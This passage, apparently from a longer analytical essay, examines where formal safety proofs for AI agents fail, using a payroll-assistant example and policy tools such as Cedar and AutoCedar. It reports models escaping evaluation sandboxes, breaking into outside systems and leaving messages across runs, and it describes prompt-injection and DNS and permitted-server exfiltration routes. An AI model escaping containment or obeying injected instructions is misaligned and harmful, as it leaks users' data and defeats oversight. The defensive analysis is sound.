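A proof that allows for failing firewalls still covers only the events that somebody put into the model. Moon and Varshney list three sources of safety failures in a deployed system: the proof does not go through, a real effect bypasses the model, or the proved property does not capture what the operator intended. Each of them breaks a link in the following chain, where A ⊆ B means that everything in A is also in B:

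*real effects ⊆ modelled effects ⊆ effects the rule permits ⊆ effects the operator accepts*

A proof establishes the middle link. The first link is effect exclusivity, and a specification gap breaks the last.

The verifier detects only failed proofs. Suppose the payroll assistant's email gate has a forgotten branch that sends error reports without checking the address. Dafny would reject the proof at that branch, and the operator would find out before the assistant handled any salaries. A failed proof can also be a false alarm, for example when the reading rule holds but nobody has supplied the extra fact about the bit. A false alarm takes time to resolve but leaks no data. Missing effects and badly chosen rules are more dangerous, because the verifier still reports success.

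*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two blind spots in software that AI agents write. The "model gap" is the difference between the assumed environment and the real one, and the "requirement gap" is the difference between the written requirements and what people want. In the paper's main example, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever a client saved under a given name. The agent's version was six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but only because the test values were predictable and the program could regenerate them instead of storing them. More realistic test data would have narrowed the model gap, but the requirements would still have lacked a rule that the store must keep the data it is given, which Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to write down.

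### Effects outside the model

Moon and Varshney's theorem does not cover Python code that contacts the network directly, bugs in the operating system, or hardware faults. Their model also has no concurrency, so it cannot represent another program changing an email address between the check and the send.

Four cases that became public in 2026 illustrate how such assumptions fail in practice. As far as the published accounts show, nobody had formally verified any of these systems, so the cases test the kind of assumption a proof would need, not the proofs themselves.

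In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model were taking a test of hacking skills, with their usual safeguards off, and tried to find the solutions. Their sandbox had no direct internet access, but it could reach an internal service that downloaded and cached software packages, much like the package proxy in the previous section. The models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in that service.

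According to OpenAI's technical report from August, the outbound controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, and the agent then got out through the package service. A rule that the sandbox may connect only to that service would have held during this step. The false assumption was that the service could only supply packages. OpenAI also hadn't expected agents in separate test runs to leave messages for one another through the service, so a model that treated each run as isolated would have been wrong too.

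The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access. Anthropic and its testing partner, the security company Irregular, believed this was true, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The false assumption in this case was that the environment was offline, and the models had no barrier to break through.

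In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first review had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar severity. It also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that the systems were simulated.

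The AWS cloud service Code Interpreter runs code for AI agents. AWS originally advertised its "Sandbox" mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but the security company BeyondTrust (2026) found that code in this mode could still make public domain name lookups and send data out in them. The false assumption was that a program with no network connections cannot send data out.

AWS explained that the mode allowed lookups so that code could reach S3, its storage service. In its current documentation, AWS describes the mode as providing only "limited external network access". The new wording is more accurate, but it doesn't protect an operator whose proof still relies on the old wording. AWS blocked the lookups in April 2026. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* reports that code could still reach other organisations' storage through the permitted S3 service, as AWS had intended.

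The fourth case concerns Vercel, whose sandbox checks outgoing connections against a list of permitted destinations. In August, Tuttle (2026), writing for the company in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, explained that the real security boundary includes "every intentionally permitted destination". Two months later the security start-up AIR reported a flaw involving permitted destinations. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), an agent could make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data along, although the sandbox itself never contacted the second server. The false assumption was that an approved server makes no onward contact on the agent's behalf. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, and said Vercel needed time to work out a fix.

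The Vercel flaw counts as either a badly chosen rule or a bypassed effect, depending on how the operator worded the rule. If the rule is "the sandbox connects only to approved servers", the software satisfied it, but the rule didn't express what the operator intended. If the rule is "no data reaches an unapproved server", the wording is right, but the model leaves out the request that the approved server sends onward. As with the package proxy, an operator has to fix both the rule and the model.

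### Strangers at permitted addresses

The payroll assistant's network policy let it email anyone through the permitted mail service. Permitting a file-sharing service creates the same weakness. If the operator permits one because the auditor has an account there, the assistant can upload the salary table to any stranger's account on that service without violating the policy.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a weakness that outside researchers found in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. The agent runs in a virtual machine that has to be able to reach Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The sandbox "worked perfectly," in Anthropic's words, but the check on outgoing traffic let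 the upload through because it went to an approved destination.

Anthropic's repair checks the account as well as the host. A proxy inside the virtual machine now passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. Anthropic put the check there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. It has also stopped treating an allowlist as a filter on destinations, because permitting a domain gives the agent every function the domain offers, including some the operator may not know about.

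Even a rule that specifies the right account can go out of date. If the company changes auditors in June and nobody updates the list, the proof is still valid in July, but the total goes to the old firm. Krentsel and colleagues count such changes among the causes of the requirement gap, along with omissions, ambiguities and conflicts between requirements.

Systems such as CaMeL trust the user's request, so data can also leak when someone else wrote that request. In February 2026, during a security exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into running a prompt the researcher had written. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 runs. The label "trusted" was correct in that the text came from the user, but the user had neither written it nor understood what it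 would do, and a proof about labels would not capture that difference. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach, would have stopped the leak.

### Facts that follow from the salaries

An operator who thinks of a leak as a quoted figure might write this rule:

*If the gate emits Mail(to, body), then no figure from the salary column occurs in body.*

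The assistant could then send a team a ranking of its members by pay. If Anna earns 84,200, Carl earns 85,000, and the ranking puts Ben between them, Anna and Carl can learn Ben's salary to within 800 by comparing payslips. A ranking of five people with different salaries has 120 possible orders, so by the log₂ k bound it can reveal almost 7 bits about their pay.

A summary can reveal an individual's data. For example, a policy might forbid sending individual salaries but allow each team's median as a group statistic, even though the median in a team of three is one member's salary.

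Moon and Varshney exclude properties that depend on interpreting what the model writes, such as whether a statement is truthful. Whether a sentence discloses somebody's pay often depends on interpretation too. "Ben would have to take a pay cut to join your team" implies that Ben earns more than he would on that team, but it contains no figure, and a rule over actions and their arguments cannot detect the implication.

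Noninterference forbids all of these messages, because a different salary table would have changed them. But its formula separates the salary table, s, from everything else the assistant receives, x, and doesn't protect salary information contained in x. Suppose the company pays 5% of each salary into a pension, and the pension file is part of x. If the assistant emails that file to a supplier, the formula still holds, because changing s while x stays fixed leaves the email unchanged. The supplier can then multiply Ben's contribution of 4,210 by 20 to get his salary, 84,200.

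The formula treats s and x as independent, but in the company somebody calculates one from the other. If y is the information that really is independent of salaries, and g is the process that produces the other files, the operator needs:

*For all s, s′ and y, Out(s, g(s, y)) = Out(s′, g(s′, y)).*

Emailing the pension file violates this version. To use it, however, somebody has to know g, and therefore every place where the company's records depend on pay, such as tax forms, bank transfers, departmental budgets and old emails. In practice the operator would label all these records as secret, but would miss any that nobody remembered.

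### After the message arrives

The auditor could receive the payroll total and then forward it to a journalist. The formal model ends with the email to the auditor, so nothing the auditor does afterwards can violate the rule.

The operator could add the auditor to the model, but would then have to decide what the auditor can do. If the modelled auditor may forward anything, the agent can satisfy the rule only by sending nothing. If the modelled auditor never forwards anything, the property can be proved, but the proof depends on an assumption about a person that no software can check, so the gap has moved from the requirement to the model. Limiting what the auditor receives is more useful, since an auditor who has only the total can't forward the table.

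Several of the systems in earlier sections can guarantee that certain data leaves only after somebody has approved the release. The operator wants that person to think about the release, but a proof can establish only that they clicked "approve". Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. The high rate alone doesn't show that the approvals were wrong, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

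### The dispute over formal guarantees

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much such proofs are worth. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an ambitious programme called "guaranteed safe AI". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it among efforts to design AI systems that meet their specification with certainty or with a guaranteed probability. Part of this work is to build verifiable models of how an AI system affects its environment, using causal models or abstractions of physical laws. The document says these models "remain challenging to construct".

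Moon and Varshney's defence of formal guarantees is narrower and, for outgoing data, more convincing. They compare their method to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost. The method likewise doesn't depend on the language model's cooperation. It does depend on the specification matching the running software, which they call "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability". They argue that methods relying on the model's training or stated reasoning become harder to verify as models improve. They add that when the specification and the software diverge, engineers have an audit trail and a way to repair the fault.

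Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. People know more about what they want than they can write down, and often recognise a bad result only when they see it. They also discover new wishes. For instance, a manager may realise only after an agent has paid a large refund that such refunds need human approval. Listing every situation in advance would require a complete description of the world, which is the missing environment model. Training a system to predict people's judgements would not be enough either, because it could match every past judgement and still differ on a new case. Krentsel and colleagues therefore want evidence from actual use to feed back into the requirements and the model, with people making the important decisions.

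This argument is strongest against broad rules such as "salaries must not leave the company". It is much weaker against a small program that adds up a column and emails the result to one address once a month, because that program depends on few facts about the world. Krentsel and colleagues still accept that a sound proof settles whether a program meets its stated requirements in the modelled environment, and they cite systems such as the seL4 operating system kernel where verification has achieved this.

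Current research on AI agents is further from that standard. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found no approach that is at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the task and useful. Only run-time monitoring had demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps.

### Whether better models weaken the assumptions

Moon and Varshney are right that a more capable model doesn't make a true assumption false. If the gate controls every exit, no model can get past it, however capable. But operators don't know whether it does.

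Let q be the probability that an exit exists that the proof didn't account for, and r the probability that the AI model finds and uses such an exit if there is one. If the rule is right and the proof is correct, the probability of a leak is q × r. Suppose q is 10%. The probability of a leak is then 0.1% with a weak model whose r is 1%, and 9% with a strong model whose r is 90%, although the software and the proof are the same.

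The defenders can fairly claim that a better model can't push the figure above q. Moon and Varshney assume the worst about the model from the start, which amounts to setting r to 1. An operator who did the same is no worse off when models improve, but one who knew that the software probably had flaws and expected nobody to find them is much worse off.

The OpenAI incident is the clearest case of a rising r. OpenAI had found an earlier compromise of the package service and blocked the known weak points on 5 and 6 July. From 8 July, agents reached the internet through a separate flaw in the same service. The flaw was already there, but it took a capable model to exploit it. Anthropic likewise observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions "nobody thought to write down".

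The other cases depended less on capability. In Anthropic's incidents the internet connection was open, and in the first three it disclosed, the models used basic techniques to break into outside systems. Human researchers reported the AWS and Vercel flaws. How often a model uses an exit also depends on its inclinations. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Better training can therefore lower r even as models become more capable, but a proof cannot rely on it.

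The incidents also qualify the claim about audit trails and repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Anthropic had a record of its January incident but didn't find it until August. AWS received BeyondTrust's report on 1 September 2025 and released a fix in November, but withdrew it and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the route seven and a half months after the report. Faults in ordinary software are easier to diagnose than faults in a language model, but a repair can't prevent a leak that has already happened.

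More formal verification would probably have helped in some of these cases. A reachability check on the actual configuration of Anthropic's test environments should have found the open connection, and the proof would have failed. A check on AWS's sandbox should also have found the exit if the formal model had included name lookups. At OpenAI and Vercel, the exit depended on what an attacker could make a permitted server do. A proof that assumed the server behaved as intended would have succeeded but been wrong about the real system.

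Both laboratories now test the assumptions as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model under test try to escape under close supervision. OpenAI recommends that organisations use their own AI agents to keep attacking the guarantees they depend on, because a few unrelated changes to a system can break a guarantee without anyone noticing. Better models can therefore also lower q, if defenders find the ways out first.

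A second barrier lowers the probability further. If two barriers each have a 10% chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 1%. But if both barriers trust the same package service, a single flaw in that service can defeat both, and the chance is close to 10% again.

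## Turning an informal requirement into a specification and testing it

A second barrier doesn't help if it enforces the same badly written rule as the first, and much research on agent safety is done without written rules. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, reviewed 80 benchmarks of agent security and safety and found no requirement precise enough to verify in 85% of them. Most of those contain no requirement at all, and the rest contain goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without a definition of "unsafe".

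The benchmarks that state verifiable requirements all concern agents with a limited range of tasks, like the payroll assistant. Hong and colleagues found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the requirements in three such benchmarks. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly on tool calls, so the harder part may be deciding what to check.

### Starting from possible harm

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives rules using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Safety engineers use STPA in aviation and other high-risk fields to find harm that arises when parts interact, even if each part works properly. The analyst lists everyone the agent affects, asks what each of them values, turns each value into a possible loss, and looks for behaviour that could cause that loss. The analyst then turns the losses worth preventing into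 requirements.

In one example, without any attack or tool failure, a calendar agent moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then emails a colleague that the reason is "STD treatment".

For the payroll assistant, the list has to include the employees, although most of them never use the assistant. They value privacy about their pay, so it is a loss if someone learns a salary they aren't entitled to know. The operator's sentence covers only data that leaves the company, so it would let the assistant tell one employee what another earns. The auditor values getting the right total on time, so a late or wrong total is also a loss.

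Doshi and colleagues then turn each requirement into a rule about data flows or the order of actions. The calendar agent must keep event details from people who aren't attending, and it must email every attendee after a change. They sort such rules by whether the flow is blocked, required, allowed freely or allowed only if the user confirms it. A monitor that can only refuse actions can't enforce the required flows.

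Turning an informal requirement into a specification can lose some of its meaning. For example, one requirement is to keep private information out of notification emails, but the rule derived from it protects only event details. If the user mentions an illness in the chat rather than in the event details, the rule as worded doesn't cover it.

To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent in Alloy, a language with a tool that checks every run up to a chosen size. The tool found runs in which private data reached an outside email when the model left out the rules, but none when it included them. With the rules in place, the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. The check doesn't cover larger runs, and the researchers had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules.

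### Choosing the words a rule can use

Before writing the payroll rule, someone has to choose its vocabulary, which is the set of recipients, types of data and actions the rule can mention. A mistake in the vocabulary is more serious than a mistake in the rule itself.

*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a web app in which members of a musician's band may download her new album. If the vocabulary records only a role for each user, the rule becomes "the user's role is band member", and members of any band can download the album. If the vocabulary instead links each album to a band and each band to its members, the rule can allow only members of her band.

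The word "auditor" has the same problem, because a supplier's auditor is an auditor too. Let x be the situation in which the assistant sends the total to the company's own auditor, and y the one in which it sends the total to the supplier's. Let v(x) be the description of x in the chosen vocabulary. If the vocabulary records only roles, v(x) = v(y), and therefore:

*P(v(x)) = P(v(y)) for every rule P.*

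The operator wants to allow x and refuse y, but every rule written in this vocabulary is wrong about one of them. A solver can't expose the mistake, because it would display a request to email the total to "an auditor", which looks correct. When only the rule is wrong, the vocabulary can still express a better one, and the solver can display a request that is visibly bad.

Suppose the vocabulary contains the recipient's role, the tool that produced each figure, and a "payroll figure" label for salaries and anything the assistant computes from them. A first draft of the rule could be:

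*The assistant may email a payroll figure outside the company only if the recipient's role is "auditor" and the summing tool produced the figure.*

The operator can then compare the draft with examples:

| Example | Operator's wish | Draft rule | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll total to the company's auditor | allow | allows | nothing |
| A colleague's salary to another employee | refuse | allows | the rule, which must cover internal email |
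| Payroll total to a supplier's auditor | refuse | allows | the vocabulary, which must link auditors to companies |
| "Total" of one person's pay to the auditor | refuse | allows | the vocabulary, which must record what the tool added up |
| Pension file to a supplier | refuse | allows | the labels, which must cover that file |

The first row matters because a rule that blocks all email would pass every other test in the table.

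### Letting a language model write the rule

AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that converts plain English into Cedar. A language model writes the policy, and software checks that the tools and arguments in it exist. Cedar's solver then looks for logical errors like those in the refund and discount rules, and the model corrects any that the solver finds. AWS reports that this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figure.

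AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends specifying who may do what and when, and replacing a "reasonable" amount with a number. Precise wording can still be wrong. For example, one pattern it recommends, "when the email contains @example.com", would also accept `thief@example.com.attacker.example` if applied literally to recipients.

AWS has since extended the service to Dogwood, a language that adds conditions about earlier actions to Cedar. For web pages, the reading rule could look like this:

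```
forbid ( principal,
         action == AgentCore::Action::"fetch_page",
         resource )
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
      AgentCore::Action::"query_table"::response{
        input.table: "salaries"
      }
};
```

The rule blocks page fetches if the assistant has completed a query of the "salaries" table in the past 24 hours. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, 24 hours is the longest window available, and the history covers only one session. The rule therefore misses salaries saved in an earlier session's notes, and nobody can write a limit such as "once every twelve months" this way.

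According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service splits a document into single rules and sets aside any that Dogwood can't express, so that they don't become valid policies that enforce the wrong thing. It translates the rest and checks the resulting policies' syntax and names.

The document may also leave a choice open. In one of AWS's examples, a bank caps the amount "transferred" in 12 hours without specifying whether failed transfers count, and the generated policy counts every attempt. Anyone setting a limit on emails to the auditor would likewise have to decide whether failed sends count.

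Dogwood's temporal rules are also stateful, whereas Cedar's automated analysis relies on statelessness (InfoQ, 2026). AWS does not mention a search for rules that never apply in its account of the Dogwood pipeline.

### A reviewed target

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, fixes what a policy must achieve before a model writes it. After settling the vocabulary, a language model writes a short condition for each requirement, and a reviewer approves or rejects each condition. The reviewer can be a person or another model. Software then combines the approved conditions into a floor L, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling U, the most that it may allow. The final policy has to satisfy:

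*L ⊆ Allow ⊆ U.*

For the payroll assistant, L would contain the auditor's total, and U would exclude every other release of salary data. The operator's sentence doesn't specify whether the assistant may send suppliers other information. AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to say whether a list of permitted cases is complete. If it is, L and U are the same, and only one behaviour is acceptable. Otherwise, the policy may allow or refuse requests that are in U but not in L.

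The model then proposes a policy, and Cedar's solver compares it with the target. If the policy fails, the model gets the failed check, an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy, and usually a request that demonstrates the problem. The model can't change the target to make the policy pass. After 20 failed attempts, AutoCedar returns nothing.

On CedarBench, Vatsa and colleagues' set of 221 tasks, AutoCedar found a passing policy every time with both models tested, in fewer than three attempts on average. In a separate comparison on 100 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 84 when given the target but only one attempt, 94 with the solver's ordinary error messages, and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions. Because CedarBench supplies the vocabulary and the target, these results measure the system's ability to search for a policy rather than its ability to interpret requirements.

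Another test used 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that the system didn't see. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%). The same model working directly from the text did so in 132 (66.0%). Both had the correct vocabulary. Three AutoCedar runs didn't finish, and in the other 19 failures the policy satisfied its target but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required the policy to allow something that the reference refuses, which is the dangerous kind of error for a rule about salaries.

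Vatsa and colleagues tested vocabulary separately, with 316 requests based on requirements for healthcare, course registration and conference software. The vocabulary that AutoCedar built could express 270 of them (85.4%), and AutoCedar's policies decided 268 of those correctly (99.3%), or 84.8% of all the requests. The vocabulary therefore accounted for 46 of the 48 failures. Some of the source sentences describe workflows rather than permissions, which makes the vocabulary look worse than it is.

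Direct generation expressed 253 requests (80.1%) but decided only 109 of them correctly (43.1%). Most of its errors came from the healthcare software, where it used categories broad enough to express many requests but too broad to capture the distinctions that mattered. On the other two sets, it decided 58 of 64 requests correctly.

These figures probably overstate how well both methods work, at least on the 200 cases, because a language model wrote those requirements from structured descriptions and made them more explicit than most real documents. Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with a human reviewer.

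In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) combine solver checks with a second model that judges whether the policy matches the text. They translated 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Hong and colleagues had produced these rules with a language model and STPA, and written enforcement code for 23 of them. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar policy, which also included some restrictions taken from that code. On tasks without an attacker, the policy blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

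Mondl and colleagues present this result as evidence that their policy covers more of the 88 rules, but a policy that refused every change would score 100%. Two of the rules that applied most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before a change, and a replay can't show whether a live agent would have done so after a refusal. The result is therefore weak evidence that the policy matches what its writers meant or that an agent could work under it.

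### Rules that never apply

Suppose the salary table in the database is named "payroll", not "salaries". The event that triggers the Dogwood rule above then never happens, so the rule blocks nothing, even though its syntax is correct and the tools it names exist. Such a rule is vacuously true, because "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false.

A vacuous rule can also pass a formal proof. Suppose the model of a framework includes a list called salary_log, C is the set of company addresses, and the specification is:

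*In every reachable state, for every email m in salary_log, recipient(m) ∈ C.*

If the framework records its emails elsewhere and never writes to salary_log, that list stays empty. The induction is then trivial, because an empty list contains no bad email and no step adds one. The theorem remains true even if the assistant sends the whole salary table to a stranger.

A vacuity test checks whether a rule ever applies to anything. Here the operator could use the verifier to try to prove that salary_log is always empty. If the proof succeeds, the rule gives no protection.

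A mutation test introduces a deliberate fault and checks that the proof then fails. For example, the operator could change the gate to send a copy of every email to a stranger. The proof of the salary_log rule would still succeed, which would show that the rule is useless. Vatsa and colleagues made a similar change to the album policy by deleting its ban on downloading embargoed tracks. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads such a track. A person can judge a concrete case like this without reading the formula.

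It also helps to hide the software's code from whoever writes the property. Someone who can read the code may just describe what it already does. If the gate has no check on recipients, that person might write "the gate sends each email to the address the model chose", which is easy to prove but doesn't prevent the model from sending email to the wrong address.

Moon and Varshney built this separation into the pipeline that verified PocketFlow, in which language models write the specifications. The model that derives the property receives a description of the interface and a template, but not the code. A later step receives the code but can't weaken the property. Moon and Varshney express the separation as zero mutual information between the property and the code, given the model's inputs and weights. That formula doesn't rule out knowledge already in the weights, and the model's training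 data may have included PocketFlow's public code.

Each specification then had to pass three gates before the final proof:

- **Resolution:** the specification parses and its types are consistent.
- **Vacuity:** the proof fails when software strips out most of its content.
- **Discrimination:** the proof fails when a language model plants a plausible error in it.

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two example agents, with the code hidden and with it visible. For an agent that reads files, the template fitted and hiding the code made little difference. For an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents, the template had no field for some important effects. When the code was hidden, the model used an existing field as a stand-in, so the rule had something to check. When the code was visible, the model detected the mismatch and left the field unwritten, which made the rule vacuously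 true, like the salary_log rule.

That vacuous rule passed all three gates. The second and third gates damage the proof and check that it fails, but they target the part that connects the framework to its model. That part failed as it should, and the empty safety rule went unexamined. This case shows that the gates can't guarantee a meaningful specification. Moon and Varshney propose an additional check that every part of a safety rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. Two agents are too few to establish how often hiding the code helps.

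### Who can confirm that the rule is right

None of these tests can show whether the list names the right auditor. AWS leaves that judgement to the owner of the original document. For payroll, this is probably the finance director. They know who is allowed to receive the total but may not know that a name lookup can carry a salary. An engineer is likely to know about lookups but not about the auditor's contract, so both need to review the specification.

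A formal specification may be hard to read. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted the rules, and Sankar and colleagues corrected them by hand. The result was 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Cedar is much easier to read than Lean. In one article, AWS says that it thinks auditors without a technical background can understand Cedar, but acknowledges that people have difficulty finding logical errors in policies.

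Experiments with other formal languages give reason for caution. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, most with little experience of formal methods, whether a specification guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have averaged 50%.

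The participants did tend to answer "valid". When a specification allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and replacing the formulas with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. If people review agent policies in the same way, they will tend to approve bad ones.

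Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. In other studies they summarise, students and researchers often made mistakes when turning English into temporal logic but did fairly well at turning formulas back into English. Reviewing a rule may thus be easier than writing one. But a reviewer has to notice what a formula permits as well as restate it correctly, and Siu and colleagues' participants failed to notice what the formulas permitted. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) warns that a tool will apply a misunderstood property without any safeguard.

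Concrete cases seem to help people find errors in specifications. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), conducted at Bosch, nine of 13 participants found all the inconsistent specifications with an explained counterexample, and fewer did with the verifier's raw output. The participants saw the raw output first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. They were also looking for specifications that contradicted each other, so the study didn't test whether counterexamples help people find a rule that is consistent with the others but wrong, such as one that names the wrong auditor.

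No published user study appears to have tested whether people notice errors in policies for AI agents. Vatsa and colleagues came closest, but they measured which policy people preferred, not whether they would catch a mistake in it. They showed 14 people excerpts from two policies and asked which handled a request better. The participants chose AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers.

Until such a study exists, operators would do better to ask reviewers about specific emails than to have them approve formulas. For example, two people could formalise the payroll sentence separately, and a solver could look for an email that one version allows and the other forbids. The finance director would then only have to decide whether that email should go out. This method can find only differences that the shared vocabulary can express, so somebody still has to describe the real recipient and the real data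 in full.

An operator can also collect cases from actual use. AgentCore can run a temporal rule in a mode that logs what the rule would have refused but blocks nothing. If the log stays empty, the assistant may be behaving well or the rule may be vacuous.
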